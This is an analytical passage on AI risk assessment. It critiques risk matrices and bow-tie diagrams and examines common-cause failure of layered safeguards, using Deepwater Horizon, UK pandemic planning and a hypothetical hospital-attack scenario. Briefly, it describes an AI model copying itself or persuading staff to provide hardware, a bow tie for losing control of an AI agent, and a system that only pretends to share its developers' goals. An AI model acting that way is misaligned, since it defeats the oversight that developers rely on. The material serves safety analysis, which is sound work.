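Cox also showed that the colours can put risks in the wrong order so often that tossing a coin would work better. This can happen when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate his case as a formula, in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. Take 0.75 as the constant, and use a two-by-two grid with both cuts at 0.5:

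| | Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | low |
| Hazard B | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | medium |

Hazard A has more than one and a half times the risk of Hazard B but the lower rating. The same reversal occurs for any two hazards on this line with different ratings. Every hazard rated low has a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 and a risk of at least 0.125, while every hazard rated medium has a severity outside that range and a risk below 0.125. Ordering these pairs at random would be right half the time on average, so the matrix does worse than chance on them.

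*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats a more practical example of Cox's, based on a matrix in a US military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating. The small spill is rated medium overall because its severity is negligible, while the large spill is rated high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

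Severe harms are often rarer than mild ones, partly because organisations work hardest to prevent them. To test how much this affects risk matrices in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that people in Canada could have caught from donated blood between 1987 and 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Even so, the colours put the actual infections in a sensible order, although risks in the green cells differed a thousandfold, which is consistent with Cox's criticism of coarse ratings. Reversed pairs, in which the smaller risk gets the more serious colour, appeared only after the researchers added four hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was green.

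They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope, and that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions. The test covered only twelve infections, and the severity scores were themselves judgments. Still, the result suggests that the worst case depends on an unusually regular relationship between likelihood and severity. The result is less reassuring for AI, where nobody has the frequency data that would show when a matrix has ranked two risks in the wrong order.

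### How a matrix hides the effect of a safeguard

A developer also uses a matrix to see whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough, and here the bands cause trouble even if every estimate is right. Suppose a successful attack on a hospital cancels about 300 operations, and attackers make 200 attempts a year. The developer is considering a safeguard in two different situations:

| | Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Attacks prevented a year | Operations saved a year | Change of colour |
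|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 11% | 9% | 4 | 1,200 | red to yellow |
| Situation 2 | 9% | 2% | 14 | 4,200 | none |

In the first situation, the safeguard moves the risk down a row, so the developer may release the model. In the second, a safeguard that does three and a half times as much good leaves the risk in the same cell. A manager who wants to show progress on the matrix would pay for the first safeguard and might cancel the second. Cox concludes that an organisation cannot allocate its resources effectively using the categories alone.

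The boundary also tempts someone who estimates the likelihood at 11% to report 9%, which would permit a release. The estimate is rarely precise enough to rule out either figure. The Ministry of Defence's guide warns that experts who know the grid may, consciously or not, choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from management. A developer can reduce this bias by collecting the estimates before showing anyone the bands. It should also record the likelihood before and after each safeguard, because the colours alone would not show that the second safeguard prevented 14 attacks.

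A matrix rates each risk separately, so it does not show when several yellow risks add up to more harm than one red risk. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists this as a limitation of the method. There is no rule for how many low risks equal a medium one. A developer with 15 yellow risks may therefore satisfy its own rule while exposing hospitals to far more harm than a competitor whose only risk is red.

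### Scores and the oil industry

Many organisations add numbers to the colours by labelling the likelihood and severity bands 1 to 5 and multiplying the two labels to get a score. Krisper objects that these labels give only the order of the bands, not the distance between them, so their product has no defined meaning.

Multiplying likelihood and severity ranks understates the relative risk of rare catastrophes. If each band covers values ten times as large as the band below, a harm ranked 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity poses about the same risk as one ranked 3 for both, because it is a hundred times less likely but a hundred times more severe. Their scores, however, are 5 and 9, so the rare, severe harm looks little more than half as important.

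Wall reproduces a US Army matrix in which each score is 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the severity rank. A catastrophic event that will "almost never" happen and a marginal loss that is "highly likely" both score 2.8. According to Wall, the army gives no reason for the weights, and such numbers and colours reflect somebody's preferences about which losses to avoid. Wall considers them meaningless as a measure of risk unless the decision-maker chose them. In the hospital example, therefore, the executive who will accept the yellow risks should help decide which cells are yellow.

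Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined how the oil industry uses these scores. They searched a database of industry papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. They dropped 120 papers from before 2000, then kept only those that recommended matrices as best practice and included an example matrix. After they removed repeated examples, 30 papers remained.

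Most of the 30 had illogical colours, such as red cells with less risk than some yellow ones. In five papers a low score meant a high risk, and in the other 25 a high score did. This might seem a harmless difference in convention, but it can change the ranking. Take two risks on five-point scales:

| | Likelihood and severity, 5 = worst | Score | Likelihood and severity, 1 = worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
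| Risk A | 5 and 1 | 5 | 1 and 5 | 5 |
| Risk B | 3 and 2 | 6 | 3 and 4 | 12 |

Risk B is worse on the left, where high scores are bad, but Risk A is worse on the right, where low scores are bad. Thomas and colleagues also found that small changes in the boundaries between bands could reorder the risks. In an example typical of the industry, the top band, "catastrophic", covered every loss above $20 million, so a loss just above $20 million had the same severity as a $50 billion one, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout.

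None of the 30 papers discussed alternatives to matrices or weighed their advantages against their disadvantages, according to the abstract of *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a thesis from the same project. Thomas and colleagues also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Their sample consists of papers that promote the method, so it is weak evidence about companies that use matrices more cautiously. It also cannot show whether companies with illogical matrices have more accidents, since an experienced engineer may overrule a silly rating.

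### What readers understand

Supporters often say a matrix makes risks easy to understand. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021). Participants read about imaginary flood risks and answered questions such as which of two measures had reduced a risk's likelihood more. The likelihood bands came from the UK's national risk register, where each band covers probabilities five times as high as the one below.

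In the first experiment, participants saw either a short paragraph of text or one of three matrices. People with the standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, compared with 7.2 for people with the text, a difference that chance could explain. People with a matrix that used larger cells for larger risks averaged 7.75, and their advantage over people with the text was barely statistically significant.

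The second experiment found a much larger effect from changing the labels. Half of the participants saw the usual labels, 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show how fast the scale rises. The average score was 7.6 with the usual labels and 10.4 with the new ones. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read directly from the new labels. The advantage remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

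The new labels also helped people who saw no grid. When a separate key explained the bands, people who read text scored 10.9 and people who used the standard matrix scored 10.3. The matrix helped somewhat across the whole set of questions, which included easy ones about where a risk was. People with the standard matrix averaged 14.0 out of 24 on the full set, and people with text averaged 12.9.

These participants were not risk managers, and they saw only one or two risks at a time. A grid may help more when comparing 20 risks. Still, with the usual labels, participants answered fewer than half of the comparison questions correctly, and those questions resemble those an executive faces when choosing between safeguards.

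### The defence, and some repairs

Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices can give misleading ratings but argues that the discussion they provoke is sometimes worth more than the rating. A matrix keeps a workshop focused, produces a result quickly and directs managers' attention to the largest risks. The Ministry of Defence's guide similarly supports using one early in a project as a coarse filter, followed by more detailed analysis of the risks that stand out. This is a reasonable use for a developer who has a week to choose which of 60 possible harms to study. A matrix can separate a harm with a 30% likelihood from a similar one with a 0.01% likelihood without a full expert elicitation.

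Bratvold met the same defence when he presented the oil-industry review at a conference in 2013. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that practitioners called matrices good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold replied that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation". Both sides can be right. Two engineers who disagree about whether a risk belongs in the second or third row may usefully discover that they have different attackers in mind, but they may also spend an hour arguing about an arbitrary boundary.

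Some of the flaws are easy to fix. With tenfold bands, a team can add the two ranks instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. The harm with ranks 1 and 5 and the one with ranks 3 and 3 then both score 6, as they should. The International Maritime Organization adds ranks in this way in a matrix that the Ministry of Defence's guide reproduces. Labels such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would make the scale clearer to readers, if Sutherland and colleagues' result for fivefold bands also holds for tenfold ones.

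A team can also plot each risk as a range. *Simplistic Yet Insightful Way to Present Operational Risks* reports that groups usually agreed about consequences but argued about likelihood, and that drawing likelihood as a range gave them something to discuss. The five experts who judged the risk to the hospital's emergency department gave answers from 0.01% to 10%. A bar from the bottom row almost to the top one would show that disagreement, which a single dot at the median would hide. For severity, the team could copy the Delphi study in which experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, so nobody would have to choose between the most likely outcome and the worst one.

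*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) offers a more thorough repair, drawn from weather forecasting. It sets out a framework for issuing warnings from a matrix and a method for scoring them once the weather is known. The method scores the forecast for each severity column separately and adds the results, so forecasters get the best scores by following the warning rule honestly. Multiplying certainty by severity lacks this property, and the paper identifies that flaw as the essence of Cox's criticism. Forecasters can use the score because it rains often enough to check many warnings. An AI developer could score its ratings of frequent, mild misuse in the same way, but it would have almost no outcomes against which to check its ratings in the red cells.

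None of these repairs ensures that the team places risks accurately on the matrix. *Risk matrix input data biases*, a statistical study of matrices from industry, found that people tend to place likelihoods too near the middle of the scale and to overstate consequences. The first bias can make rare risks look more common than they are and common ones look rarer, so the team cannot correct the likelihoods by moving them all in the same direction.

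### Pandemics in the UK's national risk assessment

The British government had used a matrix to compare national emergencies for years before Covid-19. The 2015 matrix, in chapter 1 of its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, had two entries for new human diseases. Pandemic influenza had the highest impact score, 5, and a likelihood between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. "Emerging infectious diseases" had an impact score of 3 and a likelihood between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20.

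The difference came from the scenarios behind the scores. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, from the public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic, lists the worst cases that officials considered reasonable:

| Year of assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

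Officials had based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which did not become a pandemic, so they had no entry for a new non-influenza disease that spread as widely as influenza. Covid-19, caused by a relative of the SARS virus, went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK. The Inquiry rejected the defence that nobody could have foreseen such a pandemic. It called the missing scenario "a fundamental error", since outbreaks of SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had already shown the risk.

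A better matrix would not have corrected this error, because one of the scenarios was the wrong one to assess. A fully numerical ranking would have been correct for the scenarios as written, but it would have widened the gap between them. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 14% over the assessment's five-year period. At 750,000 deaths, the expected toll was about 106,000. The other scenario, at the top of its likelihood band, had a 5% chance of 200 deaths, for an expected toll of 10. The matrix placed the two entries one row and two columns apart, which if anything understated this ten-thousandfold difference.

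The two entries also treated safeguards differently. The influenza scenario left out any government response, because officials thought the effect of countermeasures was too hard to predict. The scenario for other diseases assumed that contact tracing would control the outbreak. The same grid therefore showed the risk before safeguards for influenza and the residual risk for other diseases. According to the assessments, the health department also had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received one and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

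Some of the faults do involve the format. A matrix with one entry for each risk encourages planners to choose a single scenario, and the grid had no place to record uncertainty. In 2013 the government's advisers on dangerous pathogens had described another SARS-like event as likely but said that they could estimate neither its likelihood nor its impact any further, a caveat that an impact score of 3 does not convey. Each risk was also entered separately, so the assessments did not show how a pandemic could lead to a lockdown, a recession and then a shortage of money for health care.

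Even where the ranking was right, it had little effect on prevention. Pandemic influenza had the highest impact score, yet the government planned mainly to cope with mass illness and death rather than to stop the spread. Officials could use the matrix to identify the largest risk, but not to work out which safeguards would reduce it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method in 2021, that likelihood should carry less weight in setting priorities. Planners would then pay more attention to unlikely disasters but would still need a way to choose among them. The head of the responsible secretariat told the Inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry still recommended moving from single worst cases to a wider range of scenarios. The 2022 assessment already included more general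 pandemic scenarios, and the UK government says it has since brought more outside challenge into the process.

### Matrices in AI governance

AI developers and regulators have adopted the same tools. Ziosi and colleagues' review of AI risk management takes its techniques from IEC 31010, an international standard that includes the matrix. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms. They can express the result as a risk score, a matrix or a probability distribution, or in another suitable format. The estimate may be qualitative, so a developer can describe a risk as "moderate" or place it in a matrix cell defined by verbal ratings of likelihood and impact. The developer sets separate criteria for whether that risk is acceptable.

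This flexibility has a good reason, because forcing a developer to state that a model has a 0.3% chance of causing an epidemic could make a guess look like a measurement. But a qualitative rating makes the effect of safeguards almost impossible to check. If a developer reports that its classifier has reduced the risk to hospitals from "high" to "moderate", a regulator cannot tell whether the likelihood fell from 11% to 9% or from 60% to 2%. The code also accepts matrices with numerical bands, which would at least show the regulator where the boundaries are.

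*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI provider's framework, which adds "observability" to likelihood and severity and multiplies the three to score each hazard from 1 to 64. Hazards that are easier to detect score lower. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as the maximum of 64 suggests, a hazard with the greatest severity, a likelihood of 2 and an observability of 1 scores 8. A hazard with half that severity rank, the same likelihood and an observability of 3 scores 12, so it looks more urgent. Krisper criticises an older engineering method for also including detection as a factor, because detecting a hazard does not make it less severe. Detection can prevent harm if someone has time to act on it, as when account monitoring stops an attacker halfway through a campaign. But it then reduces the likelihood of harm, so counting it again as a third factor gives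 the developer credit twice for one safeguard.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) objects to legal duties that push organisations towards matrices and coloured "heat maps". It argues that this makes little sense in a field that already uses numbers to train, calibrate and test models. A company can often use those numbers directly to assess risks such as inaccurate output or leaked personal data. They are much less useful for rare, severe misuse, because a developer that abandons the matrix still has to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would do.

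## Bow-tie diagrams and layers of safeguards

Unlike a risk matrix, a bow-tie diagram shows the safeguards that act on a risk. The analyst writes an undesired event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Lines connect the causes to the event and the event to its consequences, and the analyst draws each safeguard as a barrier across one of these lines. The lines fan out on both sides of the event, which gives the diagram its name. The left half is a simplified fault tree and the right half a simplified event tree.

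The method came from the chemical industry. David Gill, an engineer at the British company ICI, presented it on an internal course in 1975, and the 1979 course notes included his paper on it, according to a history of ICI's safety work from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* places those notes at the University of Queensland in Australia, but according to IChemE, the university's staff received them only in 2007. Few companies used bow ties for major hazards before 1988, when explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, according to TUHH's *Bow-tie analysis* (2019), and the rest of the oil industry soon followed.

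Most bow-tie diagrams contain no probabilities. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, by Krishna, McGrath and colleagues, describes the method as qualitative. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* warns that the method provides no framework for judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. To judge that, an analyst has to test each safeguard and then calculate how often all of them fail at once.

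### A bow tie for the hospital

Engineers call the event in the middle the top event. It is the moment when they lose control of the hazard, before the harm occurs. In the hospital example, the top event is an attacker getting enough help from the model to break into a hospital's computer systems.

The threats on the left could include an unskilled attacker who could not break in without help, a skilled one who uses the model to work faster, and a thief who has taken over a legitimate customer's account. The consequences on the right could include locked patient records, cancelled operations and a closed emergency department. One path through the diagram looks like this:

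*unskilled attacker → trained refusal → classifier → account monitoring → TOP EVENT → separated networks → offline backups → emergency department closes*

The three barriers before the top event are preventive, and the two after it are recovery barriers, which limit the damage. Each has conditions that weaken it:

| Barrier | How it interrupts the path | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines to help | The developer retrains the model for another purpose |
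| Classifier | A separate program blocks the request | Staff loosen its settings after complaints about false alarms |
| Account monitoring | Staff close the account before the attacker has enough help | Alerts arrive faster than staff can read them |
| Separated networks | An attacker in one hospital system cannot reach the others | A department adds a connection for convenience |
| Offline backups | The hospital restores its records | Nobody has practised restoring them |

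Engineers call the conditions in the last column escalation or degradation factors. Koessler and Schuett note that more detailed bow ties also include controls against these conditions, such as a rule that a second person must approve any change to the classifier's settings.

A single failure rate can hide the effect of such conditions. Suppose the monitoring team misses 6% of attackers on weekdays and 20% at weekends, when fewer people are on duty. If attempts come evenly through the week, the team misses 10% on average, but an attacker is more than three times as likely to go undetected on a Saturday as on a Friday. *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for assessing the risks of autonomous systems while they run, lets each barrier's chance of success depend on current conditions.

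The position of a barrier also matters. Staff who close an account after the attacker has enough help are too late to prevent the top event, but they may still reduce the harm by warning the hospital. An analyst who drew account monitoring on both sides of the diagram and treated it as two barriers would count the same overworked team twice. The backups and separated networks belong to the hospital, so the developer cannot maintain them or assume that every hospital has them.

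### What counts as a barrier

Safety engineers usually ask whether a proposed barrier could block the path by itself, whether it is independent of the other barriers, and whether someone can check that it works.

Many safeguards fail the first test. An alert from the monitoring software stops an attacker only if somebody reads it, decides that it is serious and closes the account, so the barrier consists of all these steps together. A written policy against misuse does not stop an attacker by itself. Staff training may help keep the monitoring barrier working, but it belongs on the diagram as support for that barrier, not as a separate one. Otherwise a path with ten boxes could look safer than one with three, even if seven of the ten were policies and training courses.

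Two barriers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. If the developer builds its classifier from the model that the classifier is supposed to screen, a request that the model fails to recognise as harmful may get past the classifier for the same reason.

The classifier is the easiest safeguard to check, because the developer can send it thousands of test requests and count how many it blocks. Account monitoring is harder to check, because a realistic test takes weeks and the staff should not know about it.

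### How much three barriers are worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual failure rates. Suppose each of the developer's three preventive barriers fails one time in ten. All three then fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attempts, or 1 in 1,000. With 200 attempts a year, the developer should expect 0.2 top events a year, or one every five years. If its limit is one a year, the expected rate is well within it.

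Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a single cause that defeats all three at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the probability that a barrier fails and *β* (beta) the share of its failures that come from the common cause. Then:

Probability that all three fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)³

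The first term is the chance that the common cause occurs, which is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The second is the chance that all three barriers fail for separate reasons, which is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0107, so roughly 1 attempt in 93 gets through. That amounts to about 2.1 successful attempts a year, which exceeds the developer's limit even though each barrier still fails one time in ten.

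| Share of failures with a common cause | All three barriers fail | Expected top events a year | Limit of one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | met |
| 4% | 1 in 205 | 0.98 | just met |
| 10% | 1 in 93 | 2.1 | broken |
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 10 | broken |
| 100% | 1 in 10 | 20 | broken |

The verdict changes if just over 4% of failures have a common cause. Few experts could say confidently whether the true share is 2% or 10%, so the release decision may depend on a number that nobody has estimated.

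A fourth barrier that also fails one time in ten would lower the expected number only from 2.1 to 2.0 a year if the same cause defeats it too. Removing the common cause would lower it to about 0.15. A developer with money for one improvement should therefore look for a weakness its safeguards share before it adds another safeguard of the same kind.

The developer can also test for a common cause of failure by attacking the whole system. In 1,000 realistic test attempts, it should expect one to get past all three barriers if their failures are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of the failures have a common cause. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each barrier would let through about 100 attempts in either case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes practice among leading AI developers, recommends testing safeguards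 individually and together, partly because safeguards that work in isolation can be vulnerable in combination.

### Why AI safeguards may fail together

Several developers, including OpenAI, rely on layers of safeguards, which engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends multiple independent and overlapping layers, but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own. In the usual picture, each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. For AI, there are several reasons to expect the holes to line up more often than they would by chance.

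Layers of safeguards may not be independent, because they may learn from the same data. If the developer trains both the model's refusals and the classifier on one collection of harmful requests, both may fail on a kind of request that the collection lacks. Developers may also build several safeguards from the same or similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines the use of AI to write, protect and test software, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. More capable models could therefore strengthen each layer while making the layers less independent.

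Attackers make the problem worse because they adapt and can keep looking for something that defeats every layer. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of a phishing detector. An attacker whose first 100 attempts fail uses what they learned to design the 101st, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

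Even without a common cause or any learning, differences between attackers can have the same effect. Suppose the 200 attempts include 20 by skilled attackers, and that for each kind of attacker the barriers fail independently:

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Each barrier fails | All three fail | Expected top events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 180 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| Skilled | 20 | 55% | 16.6% | 3.33 |
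| All | 200 | 10% on average | 1.7% | 3.35 |

Each barrier still fails one time in ten overall, yet the expected number of top events is about 17 times the number given by multiplying the average failure rates. The skilled attackers cause nearly all of these events, which is another reason to ask experts about novices and skilled attackers separately.

There are still few measurements of AI safeguards, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of a seven-layer defence in which failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs of layers the researchers could measure.

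Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether techniques for giving AI systems safe goals would fail together. They point out that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the failures were perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measured failures, but it gives developers a reason to prefer a somewhat weaker technique if it fails under different conditions from the ones they already use.

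*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests that safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, which might provide such a difference. The hospital developer could train the classifier on data from another source, base account monitoring on payment and login records as well as the text of requests, and let the monitoring team close accounts without asking the sales department.

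### Eight barriers on the Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which the company Transocean owned and BP had hired. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well and exploded on the rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) set out eight key findings, each about a defence that had failed to stop the accident:

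| Barrier | What happened, according to BP |
|---|---|
| Cement around the steel lining of the well | It let oil and gas into the well |
| Cement and a valve at the bottom of the lining | Both failed to keep the oil and gas out |
| Pressure test of the seal | The crew and BP's site leaders accepted a result that indicated a leak |
| Monitoring of the well | The data showed signs of a leak about 40 minutes before the crew acted |
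| First response | The crew sent the flow to a separator on the rig instead of overboard |
| Gas separator | The flow overwhelmed it, and gas poured onto the rig |
| Fire and gas system | Ventilation probably drew gas into the engine rooms, where it could ignite |
| Blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed | Three emergency methods failed to seal the well |

The eight barriers were far from independent. If they had been, and each had failed one time in ten, all eight would have failed together once in 100 million attempts. The pressure test could help only if people interpreted it correctly, and those who accepted its result had less reason to suspect a leak when the later signs appeared. The separator failed because of the choice made in the first response. The explosions and fire very likely disabled the main emergency method for closing the well, so that safeguard was least likely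 to work when it was needed.

The blowout preventer also had two control units meant to back each other up. Investigators found a faulty valve in one and batteries with too little charge in the other. BP found signs of weakness in the testing and maintenance of the blowout preventer, which could have allowed both of these seemingly separate faults to go unnoticed.

BP concluded that no single action or inaction had caused the accident. Its report attributed many of the problems to the contractors Transocean and Halliburton, which angered both companies, according to PBS's *8 Key Failures Led to Gulf Oil Spill, BP Report Says* (2010). BP's investigators excluded wider systemic issues and suggested the company might examine them later.

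The National Oil Spill Commission, the official inquiry that President Obama set up, did look at those issues. It concluded that the underlying cause was "a single overarching failure - a failure of management" at BP, Halliburton and Transocean (quoted in McCoy, 2011, *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*). The commission thought better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout by helping people recognise the risks and tell one another about them. It called the root causes systemic and the combined risk from the mistakes "unreasonably large and avoidable" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel*).

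A bow tie of the well could have included all eight barriers and still missed this common cause, because poor management is not confined to one path. The hospital developer could have the same problem if one executive sets the release date, the classifier's budget and the number of people who monitor accounts, since pressure to release early could then weaken all three safeguards. An analyst can show this by listing release pressure as a weakening condition under every barrier it affects, and can then look for a control against it, such as a safety team that reports to someone other than that executive.

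### Bow ties for AI

In their 2023 survey of techniques for AI developers, Koessler and Schuett recommend bow ties because they are simple and focus attention on safeguards. In one of their examples, a model copies itself during or shortly after training. The causes include the model gaining access to extra hardware or persuading someone to provide it, and the preventive barriers include requiring several people to authorise access. If the model does copy itself, staff may not know whether they have found every copy, so the recovery barriers include automatic detection of copies and a response plan. Physical access controls appear on both sides of this diagram. If someone inside the company could get around them, both prevention and recovery would be weaker than the diagram suggests.

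Koessler and Schuett also warn that a bow tie often only records what its makers already know. A detailed one could help an attacker, so developers need to keep it secure.

Safeguards are easy to misplace, as another published example shows. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, one top event is a model providing information on making bioweapons. The catalogue lists red teaming as a preventive barrier and censoring the model's output as a recovery barrier. But red teaming is a test and doesn't stop anyone by itself. Censoring the output would keep the information from reaching the user, so it should come before the top event.

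Touzet and colleagues give a bow tie for people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent, with red teaming, limits on computing power and interpretability tools (which help researchers see how a model works inside) as preventive barriers. Of these, only the limits on computing power could restrain the agent directly, because the other two produce findings that somebody must act on. The recovery barriers include an internationally coordinated shutdown, which the diagram shows in the same way as existing safeguards. The example has no probabilities, so it is useful as a list of things to investigate but does not measure how much protection the barriers provide.

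Researchers have also used bow-tie diagrams to interview developers. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), people who build AI agents chose a risk they had tried to reduce and placed it at the centre of the diagram. The interviewers then asked which controls they had applied to each cause, and what difficulties and trade-offs those controls had involved. These are good questions for the hospital developer's engineers, who may know that a documented barrier rarely works.

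A preprint from June 2026 gave every part of an AI bow tie a number. Its top event is that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Six threats could lead to it, each with two or three preventive barriers. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the failure rates of its barriers and adds up the six results. With the central input values, the total is about 12.4%. Across 1,000 simulated runs with varying inputs, the median was 12.8% and the 90% range was 11.3% to 14.4%.

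That range is surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain event. The inputs came from existing literature and surveys, not from a new panel of experts. According to the notes, no direct quotation supports the figures for 11 of the 17 preventive barriers, which were inferred from more general statements. For example, sandboxing, which means confining an AI to a sealed-off environment, is given a 60% chance of failure. The evidence for this includes role-playing games in which one person pretended to be an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. Some of the threat probabilities draw on earlier estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the result's agreement with such estimates is not very informative.

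The range is narrow mainly because each simulated run draws every input separately, so high and low values tend to cancel out. "Scalable alignment techniques" appear as a barrier against three of the threats, but the simulation draws a separate failure rate for each threat, as if an error in one rate had no bearing on the others. The model also assumes that barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the same central values would give about 38%. The preprint acknowledges that correlated failures could raise the risk, but its 90% range does not account for them. Full probabilistic models can represent such connections, though someone still has to estimate how strong they are.

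### Accidents in which no barrier fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to the whole approach. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that bow ties and similar tools treat an accident as a chain of failures that a barrier can interrupt. In modern systems, she writes, accidents increasingly happen when every part works as its designers intended but the parts interact unsafely. Software is the clearest case, since it does not wear out and usually does exactly what its programmers specified, even when that is dangerous. In slides from a talk, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, she treats bow ties, falling dominoes and slices of cheese as different pictures of the same chain of failures.

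Her main example is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed from earlier tests that the liquid could not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, producing gas. An automatic safety system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too quickly for the relief valves to release it. The reactor burst even though the protective devices had worked as designed.

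Something similar could happen in the hospital example. Suppose a hospital's own security staff ask the model to help them analyse malicious software during an attack. The classifier blocks their requests because they look harmful, and account monitoring detects a pattern of such requests and closes the account. Both barriers have worked as designed, and the bow tie would show them as working, but the hospital has lost help when it most needed it.

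Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of control loops in which people or programs give commands and receive feedback. For each command, such as closing an account, they ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing when someone needs it, wrong in the circumstances, too early or late, or applied for too long or too short a time. They then look for possible causes, such as a monitoring team that cannot tell a hospital's defenders from its attackers.

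The best comparison that Leveson cites concerned a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined it using HAZOP, an older method in which a team considers how each part of a process might depart from its intended operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. After the fire, a separate team found the flaw using STPA, without knowing that the fire had happened and with only information from before the plant opened. The STPA team had less than half as many people and less than half the time. This is encouraging evidence for STPA, but it comes from one plant and a comparison with HAZOP rather than bow ties. Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

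Slater and Hill observe that the bow tie remains popular after some forty years because its diagrams prompt focused discussion, and they propose extending it rather than abandoning it. Koessler and Schuett consider STPA much more complicated and say that its advantage over established methods is still contested, because it may find different causes of accidents but not more of them. They recommend starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the complex parts.

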